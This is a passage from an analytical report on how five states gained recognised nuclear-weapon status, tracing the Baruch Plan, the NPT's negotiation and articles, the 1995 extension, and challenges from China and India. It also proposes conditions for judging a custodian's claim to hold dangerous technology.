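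Other states, led by developing countries, gradually came to accept Beijing. Several American allies also thought it unrealistic to manage world problems without China. In October 1971 the General Assembly gave Beijing the seat. Loke reports that many developing countries had acknowledged China as a great power, particularly after it tested an atomic bomb in 1964. This fits poorly with any theory that bases rank on responsible conduct. Most governments that worried about the spread of nuclear weapons considered the test irresponsible, yet it helped China gain recognition.

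Loke's sources are mainly speeches, documents, histories and interviews with scholars, which are better evidence of what leaders claimed than of why. But the claims matter a good deal for judging stewardship. Roosevelt's support for China was real recognition, but it also served American strategy. An endorsement from one powerful ally should therefore count for less than acceptance by many states with different interests.

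### Six conditions for a stewardship claim

Neither Bull nor *Special Responsibilities* sets out a test for custodians of dangerous technology. This report assembles the six conditions below from these two sources, as well as Loke's work and writing on nuclear responsibility. Each condition has a sign that an outsider could look for, because a custodian's account of its own virtue is weak evidence.

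| Condition | What it means | Observable sign | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The custodian can keep the technology safe and carry out its promises | A record of accidents, thefts and near misses that outside experts can examine | Bull, on great power strength; Walker and Wheeler, on strong internal governance |
| Consent | States that give something up accept the arrangement and had some real chance to refuse | Ratification by many states, including some that do not depend on the custodian | Bukovansky and colleagues, on recognition by others; Bull |
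| Fair exchange | The excluded states receive something of real value in return | Specific promises, and deliveries that the recipients confirm | Loke, on the transaction between privilege and duty; Bull |
| Self-restraint | The custodian limits its own holdings and its use of them | Limits that cost it an advantage and that it keeps during a crisis | Walker, on restraint by nuclear-armed states; Bull |
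| Accountability | Others can demand answers and impose a cost for failure | Outside inspection, reports the custodian cannot suppress, and a way to end or revise its role | Bukovansky and colleagues, on accountable authority; Bull |
| Effectiveness | The arrangement makes the danger smaller than realistic alternatives would | Fewer holders, accidents or uses than a reasonable comparison would predict | *Special Responsibilities*, on combining practical and ethical arguments; Bull |

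Capacity is the easiest condition to abuse. William Walker and Nicholas Wheeler, whose work Considine and Souter discuss, say that a responsible nuclear state needs strong internal governance to safeguard its arsenal. Critics such as Hugh Gusterson and Shampa Biswas have objected that Western writers tend to assume that Western states are reasonable and others are not. Waltz, writing from outside postcolonial theory, also dismissed talk of more and less responsible nuclear states as "wild rhetoric". He thought that any government with the bomb has strong reasons to be careful. Even if much of this criticism is right, it still matters how a state guards its warheads, so the table judges capacity by a state's safety record rather than its national character.

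Self-restraint and accountability are also easy to confuse. Walker himself worried that nuclear states might treat good behaviour as a reason never to disarm, much as an alcoholic resists giving up drink by pointing out how well he controls it. Considine and Souter take the worry further with an idea from republican political theory, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, people who live at the mercy of nuclear states are dominated even if no bomb ever falls, and restraint by those states cannot fully answer the complaint. Not everyone accepts this conception of freedom, but even on an ordinary one, restraint is worth more if others can enforce it than if a new leader can simply abandon it.

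Holding actors accountable can change what they are responsible for. *Liberal internationalism, the practice of special responsibilities and evolving politics* defines responsibilities as what actors are held accountable for, and traces how other states and campaigners extended the Security Council's duties from security to protecting civilians. The permanent members had defended their veto as necessary for peace, but these states and campaigners began to ask them not to use it in humanitarian cases.

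Having equals helps keep a custodian accountable. *Special Responsibilities*, in a passage that Loke quotes, says that such duties partly derive from a group of peers and are partly owed to it. *Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony* (2009) extends the theory to a single dominant state, provided that others recognise its position. Others could recognise one leader, but no other state would be strong enough to hold it to account. Two custodians might watch each other closely or agree to overlook each other's failures, so outsiders would still need a way to complain.

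Effectiveness is the hardest of the six to observe because nobody can see what would have happened without the custodian. A small number of holders therefore proves little by itself. Testing effectiveness requires comparing states in similar situations inside and outside the arrangement, or at least finding evidence that a government changed a plan because of the arrangement.

Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. Great capacity does not make up for a lack of consent, and a custodian that has everyone's consent but no capacity is dangerous. The conditions can also conflict in practice, since inspectors may learn secrets that make a weapon easier to copy, and a custodian may have to act harshly to stop a determined state from building one.

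They do permit the kind of "if–then" statement that Walt found missing. If states' acceptance of a custodian depends on fair exchange and restraint, they should begin to withdraw it when the custodian stops keeping its side of the exchange or stops restraining itself, even if its power has not declined. If they instead accept the custodian as long as it is strong and withdraw when it weakens, Walt's realism explains their behavior better.

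## How did five states gain a recognised right to nuclear weapons?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its government offered to give them up under international control. By 1968 five states had them, and the two strongest had drafted a treaty that gave those five a separate legal status. No one had planned a group of five. Governments failed to agree on abolishing the bomb, and by the time they agreed to stop more states from getting it, five had already tested one.

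### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, as Truman, Attlee and King had proposed. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, told the Commission the terms on which his country would give up the bomb. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, license and inspect the rest, and control the world's uranium and thorium. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse.

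This would have made inspection easier, because any dangerous plant not run by the Authority would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to guess what its owner intended. Baruch agreed with Truman that somebody had to hold the technology in trust, but he wanted the trustee to be an international body, and the United States would eventually have come under it like every other country.

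States would first have to agree on a system of control and on penalties for breaking it, and the system would have to be working. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its full technical knowledge. Baruch said a country needed "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon.

He also insisted that no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He estimated that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left too little time for a long debate.

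Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled home that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, after which controls could follow. In February 1947, according to the *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko called the American plan one-sided and said it would give one country a monopoly. He complained that it delayed the ban indefinitely while the United States went on making bombs, which he called a lever for political pressure.

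Gromyko had a fair complaint about the order of steps in Baruch's plan, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had the bomb. His own plan would have required the United States to destroy its weapons in return for a promise that nobody could yet check.

Gromyko had a weaker case on the veto. He accepted that violators deserved punishment and that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote. But he said that dropping the veto over sanctions would violate the UN Charter and would mean assuming from the start that the great powers might be the violators. That assumption was reasonable, because the great powers were the states most able to build a bomb.

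On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a New York newspaper article, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) reported that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement. Gromyko's speech six weeks later showed that this was too hopeful. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947.

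Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, to show how closely they managed the Soviet position. He does not infer from this that they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so they needed a respectable counter-proposal. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

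The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

### From abolition to non-proliferation

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing the UN General Assembly in 1958 to deal with the spread of nuclear weapons separately from their abolition. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an international agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them or pass on the information needed to make them, and states without them would promise not to make or acquire them. The resolution did not require states that already had nuclear weapons to give any up. When the Assembly debated the finished treaty in 1968, a draft resolution commending it listed the Irish resolution among its precedents.

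For several years the main obstacle was NATO. The United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several allies would own and crew together, and the Soviet Union thought this would bring West Germany too close to the bomb. Non-aligned states meanwhile wanted to know what they would get for their promise. In November 1965 the Assembly adopted resolution 2028, entered in the UN's records as the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966). It set out five principles for a treaty:

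1. It should have no loopholes that would let any state spread nuclear weapons.
2. It should strike an acceptable balance of responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
3. It should be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament.
4. It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
5. It should not prevent groups of states from making their own regions free of nuclear weapons.

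The second principle mattered most to the states that would have to forgo nuclear weapons. It was also vague, since the Assembly did not specify how to weigh their promise never to build a weapon against other states' promise to negotiate about the weapons they already had.

Washington and Moscow settled the NATO question between themselves in 1966. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in some of the negotiations, describes how they did so in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). American officials, he writes, gradually gave up the shared fleet but would not accept a treaty that altered existing NATO arrangements or forbade allies to consult about nuclear defence. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that any agreement should rest on a pledge that the United States would never give up its veto over the use of the weapons. The Soviet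 foreign ministry decided that it could accept consultation if the treaty did not mention it.

The compromise banned the transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them. American bombs could therefore stay in West Germany under American control, and NATO ministers could discuss when to use them. There would probably have been no treaty without this allowance, because the United States would not have dismantled its alliance arrangements to get one. A critic could still call it the kind of loophole that resolution 2028 had warned against.

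On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. They left the article on inspection blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The U.S. State Department sent its *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* to embassies around the world and told diplomats to ask governments for their support.

### What the other states got changed

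The Geneva committee had eight non-aligned members: Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. The American and Soviet co-chairmen controlled the draft, but they needed these states and many others to sign it.

Mexico made the most successful proposals. In September 1967 its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a legal duty for the advanced nuclear states to help others develop peaceful nuclear technology. He argued that states which permanently gave up weapons research should receive the scientific benefits of the experiments they would forgo. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a briefing by the National Security Archive, describes how American and Soviet negotiators reworked his texts until both governments could accept them, mainly to build support for the treaty.

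The superpowers weakened Castañeda's text on disarmament. The August draft mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Castañeda wanted an article in which each nuclear-weapon state would promise to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of measures, including an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers added an article, but they dropped the list and placed the duty on every party, so Mexico had the same duty to negotiate as the United States. Sweden later secured the words "at an early date" and an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament.

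Castañeda also wanted other states to share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals. His text, in a cable that the National Security Archive has published, would have stopped suppliers from withholding this help because of "extraneous considerations". The final article has no such phrase. India and Brazil wanted the right to build peaceful explosive devices themselves, and the superpowers refused, since a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. (The article turned out to be worth very little. The United States ended its programme in 1973 and the Soviet Union stopped in 1988, after 124 explosions.)

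Italy and other states disliked making a permanent commitment. The August draft had no time limit, but the draft of January 1968 set an initial term of 25 years. A delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the text had by then grown from eight articles to eleven, and that the blank inspection article had been filled in. The March draft added the option of a conference every five years to review how the treaty was working.

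Non-nuclear states also asked the nuclear powers to promise not to attack them with nuclear weapons, and to help them if another state did. The treaty included neither promise. In June 1968 the Security Council passed a resolution that welcomed the intention of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to seek immediate Council action against a nuclear attack. Each of the three could veto such action, so the assurance was of little use to a country that feared one of them.

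The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, describes the treaty's final text as largely the product of bilateral American and Soviet negotiations. That seems right about who drafted the text, though other states won significant changes on technology, the treaty's duration and the principle of disarmament. None of those changes limited how many weapons the five could have or what they could do with them.

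After final amendments in May, the General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The International Atomic Energy Agency recorded the four opponents as Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia. France, India, Brazil and Argentina were among the abstainers. The vote is good evidence of wide support, but it was not binding, and Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty despite voting in favour. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970.

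### Who owes what

The table lists the main duties in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Means of checking or enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | Nuclear-weapon states | None in the treaty |
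| II | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Inspection under Article III |
| III | To accept IAEA inspection of all peaceful nuclear material | Non-nuclear-weapon states | The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council |
| III | To export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under inspection | All parties | Inspection in the receiving state |
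| IV | To take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology | All parties, with a further duty on those able to help | None in the treaty |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All parties | None, apart from criticism at review conferences |

Article I leaves the nuclear-weapon states free to build more weapons, improve them, and station them on an ally's territory under their own control. They may not transfer a weapon to anyone, even each other, but the ban on helping with manufacture applies only to help for non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States can therefore help Britain design a warhead without breaking the treaty.

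Article III requires inspections only in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. India, Brazil, Sweden and others objected and wanted the nuclear powers to accept inspection too. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium complained that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, though Timerbaev thought this was partly a polite cover for reluctance to give up the bomb. In December 1967 Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those directly linked to national security. Britain made a similar offer three days later. The Soviet Union made no offer at the time and did not accept inspection until 1985, and then only of a few dozen sites.

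These offers addressed the complaint about commerce better than the complaint about inequality. The IAEA had little money and inspected very few sites in the nuclear-weapon states, and other governments learn nothing about American warheads from an inspection of an American power station. Inspectors can catch Japan breaking its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but judging whether the United States is negotiating disarmament in good faith is not part of their job.

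Enforcement is just as uneven. The IAEA reported Iraq to the Security Council in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. The Council can impose sanctions, but the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT are now also the five with a veto there, so each can block punishment of itself or a friendly state. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto for everyone, including the United States.

Article IV was the main concession to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. It affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided that a state keeps that promise. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the article a "ransom" that had got somewhat out of control. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a State Department analyst warned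 in 1968 that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" while in the treaty and then leave it.

Article X lets a state withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it does not need anyone's approval. This makes the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons weaker than it looks, although a state that withdrew would alert its neighbours that it was probably about to acquire them.

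Article VI sets no timetable for disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them in good faith, but the opinion was not binding. The Marshall Islands later sued Britain, India and Pakistan over their failure to negotiate. In 2016 the Court dismissed the cases without ruling on whether they had failed to negotiate, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the cases began.

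That leaves the review conferences, which work by consensus, so any party can block a critical conclusion. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) reports that the 191 parties failed to agree on an outcome in May 2026, despite four drafts from the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam. It was the third failure in a row, which Viet calls "disastrous for this regime" in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

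### Why five

Article IX.3 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state, without naming the five, as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. China met the deadline by a little over two years, while India's first test, in 1974, came too late for it to qualify.

The advantage of a cut-off date is that no state can join the group later by building a bomb. If the drafters had defined the group as "states that have nuclear weapons", any new state that tested a bomb would have been rewarded with a change in legal status. But the drafters were only recording which states already had the bomb. They did not ask whether those states guarded their warheads well or behaved with restraint, and in 1967 China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution.

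France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. For the treaty's first 22 years, they met its definition of a nuclear-weapon state but had no obligations to the other parties under it. Each of the five can block a change to this definition, because Article VIII requires every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to approve any amendment.

### The 1995 extension

The treaty's initial 25-year term gave the other parties some leverage. Article X required the parties to decide by majority, when that term ended, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. With fixed periods, the other parties could use the prospect of expiry to press the five on disarmament, but they also risked ending up with no treaty, which would have hurt many of them more than it hurt the five.

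At the conference in New York, the nuclear powers defended their record. According to the Acronym Institute, Britain said it was fully committed to good-faith negotiations and that nuclear disarmament remained its ultimate goal. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, after the conference president found that a majority supported an indefinite extension.

They got several promises in return. The five undertook to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal. The parties agreed to complete a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests and to negotiate a ban on producing material for weapons, and they strengthened the review conferences. America's Best History, a reference website, notes that they also passed a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass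 destruction. The resolution mattered to Arab states, which did not want to be bound for ever while Israel stayed outside the treaty.

Timerbaev says the extension came only after the nuclear-weapon states had recommitted to seeking the elimination of their arsenals. But the extension took effect at once and the parties could not reverse it, while the promises depended on what the nuclear-weapon states did later. The states that had accepted those promises no longer had a deadline to use as a threat. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

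### A right, or a fact with a date?

Some governments think the NPT gives the five a right to their weapons. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, told Parliament in February 2007 that the treaty made Britain's right to possess nuclear weapons absolutely clear. There is a respectable argument for this view. The drafters created a class of nuclear-weapon states, forbade everyone else to acquire the weapons, and did not forbid the five to keep them. States are generally free to do what international law does not prohibit.

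The opposing view is that the treaty only records who had the bomb in 1967, pending disarmament. Article IX.3's definition of a nuclear-weapon state begins "For the purposes of this Treaty", which suggests that it only determines which of two sets of duties a party has. The treaty explicitly mentions rights to peaceful nuclear energy, to regional nuclear-free zones and to withdrawal, but never a right to possess nuclear weapons. In the preamble, the parties also express a desire for the "liquidation of all their existing stockpiles", which would be odd if some of them had a permanent right to keep those stockpiles.

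The two sides are partly using "right" in different senses. A person may have a right to do something merely because no rule forbids it, as anyone may pick up a coin in the street. A stronger right places a duty on other people, as an owner's right to a house requires them to stay out. Britain has a right in the weaker sense under the NPT, since having nuclear weapons does not breach the treaty. But other states have not promised in the treaty to respect British possession indefinitely, and they remain free to demand that it end.

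The weaker right is not unique to the five, since India has it too, being outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike India, the five can belong to the treaty and keep their weapons. That recognition is real and has brought them standing and easier nuclear trade, but it falls well short of a finding that they deserve to be custodians.

Even if possession is read as temporary, it could last a very long time, because the five may keep their weapons until negotiations succeed and nobody can make the negotiations succeed. After 1995, several non-nuclear states, including Ireland and South Africa, insisted that indefinite extension of the treaty did not mean indefinite possession of the weapons. Their position is legally sound, but they had no way to enforce it.

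Walker explains how states could live with this disagreement. He places the problem in a longer history, in which industry and science since the nineteenth century had greatly increased the harm states could do to one another. In his account, the nuclear order that took shape in the 1960s combined two systems. Under managed deterrence, a recognised group of states kept nuclear weapons to prevent war, subject to rules and limits that were supposed to become stricter. Under managed abstinence, the other states gave up the weapons in return for security, technology and the prospect of disarmament. Some states belonged to both systems. West Germany, for example, abstained from building a bomb but relied on American ones for its defence.

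Deterrence and abstention each made the other easier to accept. Deterrence is simpler to manage among five states than among twenty-five, and abstaining is less risky if the five are careful. Walker's account also shows why vagueness about rights was useful in 1968. It allowed all the states to sign the same text, even if the five thought their weapons were legitimate and the rest thought they were tolerated for now.

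But the commitments behind the two systems were not equally firm. The abstainers made theirs in a treaty that now has no expiry date. The limits on deterrence came mostly from separate American and Soviet agreements, in which the abstainers had no say. The first agreement on offensive missiles, signed in 1972, was to last five years, and the United States withdrew from its companion treaty on missile defences in 2002.

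## Why did most states accept the nuclear hierarchy, and how have others contested it?

The NPT gave states without nuclear weapons a permanent duty not to acquire them, in exchange for promises they could not enforce, and nearly all of them joined anyway. Most gave up very little by joining. Jamaica and Iceland, for example, had no weapons programme, so their membership is weak evidence that they thought the hierarchy was right. Better evidence comes from states that could have built a bomb and chose not to. Most of these states had more than one of four main reasons: protection by an ally, fear of a neighbour's bomb, access to civil technology, and belief in the disarmament pledge.

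### Reasons for going without

After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Satō, privately told the American ambassador that if other countries had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. In January 1965 President Johnson promised him American nuclear protection. A secret study for the Japanese government later concluded that Japan could build a bomb but that doing so would isolate it and alarm its neighbours. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1976.

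When Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it accepted the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons but objected to the ranking of states. Its government said that the treaty discriminated between states and that this discrimination should end with the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Until then, it said, the nuclear-weapon states had special responsibilities because of their special status. Japan could take this position because it was protected by the US nuclear arsenal, one of those it wanted eliminated.

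Argentina and Brazil refused for decades to join the NPT, which both called discriminatory. Each had plants that could enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each worried about what the other was doing. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to sites in the other. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

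Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb, even if the United States never disarms. Fear of a neighbour is therefore probably the most durable of the four reasons, and it has the least to do with the merits of the five custodians. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the NPT's indefinite extension partly to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Graham had led the American effort to win that extension, so he had some interest in this explanation. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), likewise credits inspection with building "mutual confidence for more than five decades".

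South Korea accepted the hierarchy partly to get civil nuclear technology. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when he doubted that American troops would stay, but he also wanted foreign reactors. After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor for its 1974 explosion, Canada made ratification of the NPT a condition of selling South Korea a reactor. South Korea ratified in April 1975. The United States then made its own reactor finance and its wider relationship with Seoul depend on Park giving up a French plant for extracting plutonium, which he did.

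Sweden began working towards a nuclear bomb in the 1940s and abandoned the effort in the 1960s. Alva Myrdal, who led its delegation at the Geneva negotiations, wanted the NPT to be a step towards disarmament by all states. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she accused the two superpowers of running the arms race together.

Sweden had other reasons besides the disarmament pledge. Building a bomb would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces, and its military planners privately expected Western help in a war. In 2024 Sweden joined NATO and formally came under American nuclear protection.

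### How free was the choice?

Pressure was heaviest on states that depended on a superpower. In February 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, under a new government led by Willy Brandt, and formally stated that it relied on NATO for its security. Refusing to sign would have strained relations with the United States, its protector, and endangered the better relations with the Soviet Union that Brandt wanted.

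Brazil's signature is better evidence of consent than South Korea's, because Brazil was freer to refuse. It stayed out of the treaty for thirty years, although this somewhat limited its access to technology, and joined after its own leaders changed their minds.

Even if states consented freely, their consent may not make the hierarchy legitimate. Japan wanted protection, Brazil reassurance and South Korea reactors, and each could have accepted these from an arrangement it thought unjust. Of the four reasons, only belief in the disarmament pledge involves accepting the hierarchy itself, and then only for now and on the condition that the five are moving towards giving up their weapons. Many states have therefore agreed to go without the bomb, but it is much less clear that they have agreed to let five others keep it.

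### China's attack on the nuclear monopoly

China opposed the nuclear hierarchy before it had nuclear weapons. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. The American State Department expected more than a hundred countries to sign, and Time reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this "a referendum on all continents". China, which was still trying to build its first bomb, refused to sign. On 31 July its government accused the three powers of "attempting to consolidate their nuclear monopoly", as quoted in a hostile report by Taiwan Today.

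Some of this anger came from a quarrel with Moscow. The Chinese said Khrushchev had broken a promise to help them make atomic bombs and now wanted to share a monopoly with the Americans.

China also offered an alternative. In a letter printed in Peking Review (1963), Premier Zhou Enlai proposed that all countries renounce nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. As first steps, governments would close foreign military bases, end all nuclear tests, stop trading nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them, and create four nuclear-free zones. One zone would have covered the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

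Read literally, this was a demand for abolition. But the news report *Bomb for China* says that in October of the same year the foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that China must have modern weapons "even if China has to go without trousers". The two positions are consistent if one believes the nuclear powers will give up the bomb only once another country has it too.

China made that argument when it tested its first bomb a year later. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) said, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty". It argued that once their opponents also had the bomb, nuclear threats would work less well and a complete ban would become more likely. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a world summit on abolishing them.

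This reverses Truman's argument for trusteeship, since it treats the monopoly as the danger and one more bomb as part of the solution. Events have not supported the prediction. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, and the large cuts that followed came mainly from agreements and decisions in Washington and Moscow.

China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states. In 2024, its foreign ministry still said that China had built its weapons to "break the nuclear monopoly". That year the ministry also proposed a treaty in which the five would promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. The draft invokes the "primary responsibilities" of the Security Council's permanent members, the phrase the UN Charter's sponsors had used to justify their veto.

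China now uses the idea of special responsibility against the United States. Arms Control Today reports that at the 2026 review conference, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo referred to the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal, plainly meaning the United States. He accused it of trying to shift those responsibilities onto others by proposing arms control talks among several powers. Christopher Yeaw had justified the proposal in the opening American statement by saying that all five nuclear-weapon states have disarmament responsibilities under the NPT, so both officials were invoking responsibility to argue that someone else should act next.

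### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India never joined the NPT, and after its May 1998 tests it defended that refusal in more detail than China had. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, argued that all states have equal and legitimate security interests. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He wrote that India could accept disarmament for all states or equal security for all, but not a rule that let only five states rely on nuclear weapons.

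Singh's complaint extended to states that had no nuclear weapons of their own but were protected by an ally's. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. India sought international guarantees but did not get them. It therefore lacked the protection that had made abstention tolerable for Japan and that many of the governments now criticising India's tests had.

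Singh also blamed the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995. He wrote that India could have settled for the ability to build a weapon if nobody had formally legitimised the weapons of the five recognised nuclear powers, and he argued that the extension legitimised them permanently. Several non-nuclear parties to the treaty denied this, and the better legal reading of the treaty supports them. Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who negotiated with Singh after the tests, agreed at least that the dispute was old, writing of "long-festering differences" in a Brookings book chapter (2016).

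Singh overstated parts of his case. He described a nuclear-protected club stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok, but many countries in between, including Ukraine, were only NATO partners and had no promise of defence. His comparison with apartheid is also strained, since India was free to refuse the treaty and did. South Africa had dismantled its own bombs before apartheid ended, and Nelson Mandela's government supported extending the treaty indefinitely. Singh's point about protected allies still holds, however. A government that relies on American warheads is in a poor position to tell India that nuclear deterrence is illegitimate.

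Singh was less clear about what India wanted. He called for abolition, but he headed his closing section "Join the Club". He wrote that being a nuclear-weapon state was an objective reality, not "a status for others to grant". But he also seemed to want the recognition from others that Bull thought special rights depended on. He pointed to India's restraint, its voluntary halt to testing and its "obligation of power", as a state does when it hopes others will accept it as responsible. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests partly to Indian leaders' consensus about security and partly to "a widespread public thirst for international recognition".

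Some Indian opponents of the bomb thought their country had joined the side it once opposed. A critic in Himal Southasian argued that India had been more secure militarily before the tests than ten years earlier, and that its own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The critic did not accept opposition to nuclear apartheid as a justification for the bomb. In June 1998, the UN Security Council declared that neither India nor Pakistan could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

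### The 2008 exemption

Ten years later, India gained much of the practical benefit of that status without the title. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test to coordinate their rules for nuclear trade, had stood in the way. Since 1992, its members had refused to sell reactors or fuel to any state other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless it accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities. India would not accept this because some of its nuclear activities were for making weapons.

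In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a different approach, saying that India, as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology, should have "the same benefits and advantages as other such states". India agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones and to open the civil ones, including 14 of its 22 reactors, to inspectors. On 6 September 2008 the suppliers' group, then 45 governments deciding by consensus, exempted India from the rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, but gave way after the United States lobbied heavily and India reaffirmed its halt to testing.

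There was a decent case for the exemption. India had broken no promise under the NPT, and it had a fairly good record of keeping its technology from spreading. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, supported the deal, which put more reactors under inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel for power stations would leave India more of its own scarce uranium for weapons.

India's 2008 exemption weakened the reasoning behind the rules more than it changed their text. Until then, any state outside the five recognized nuclear powers had to forgo nuclear weapons to get full access to nuclear trade, and South Korea had ratified the NPT partly for that access. The exemption let India have the trade and keep its weapons, while states that had forgone them got nothing extra.

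The basis for special treatment also changed, from a fixed date to a state's conduct. The NPT's cut-off date is arbitrary, but no government can get around it by lobbying. Whether a state is "responsible" is a matter of judgement, and in this case suppliers decided under pressure from a superpower that wanted India as a partner. Pakistan asked for similar terms and did not get them. Its record of selling nuclear technology could justify the refusal, but its lesser value to Washington could also explain it. A standard based on conduct may be fairer than one based on a date, but only if somebody applies it evenly.

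India has not been admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When it applied in 2016, China led the opposition, arguing that new members must belong to the NPT. China had attacked the nuclear monopoly in 1963, but it was now defending the treaty's distinction between members and outsiders.

### Demands for abolition from inside the treaty

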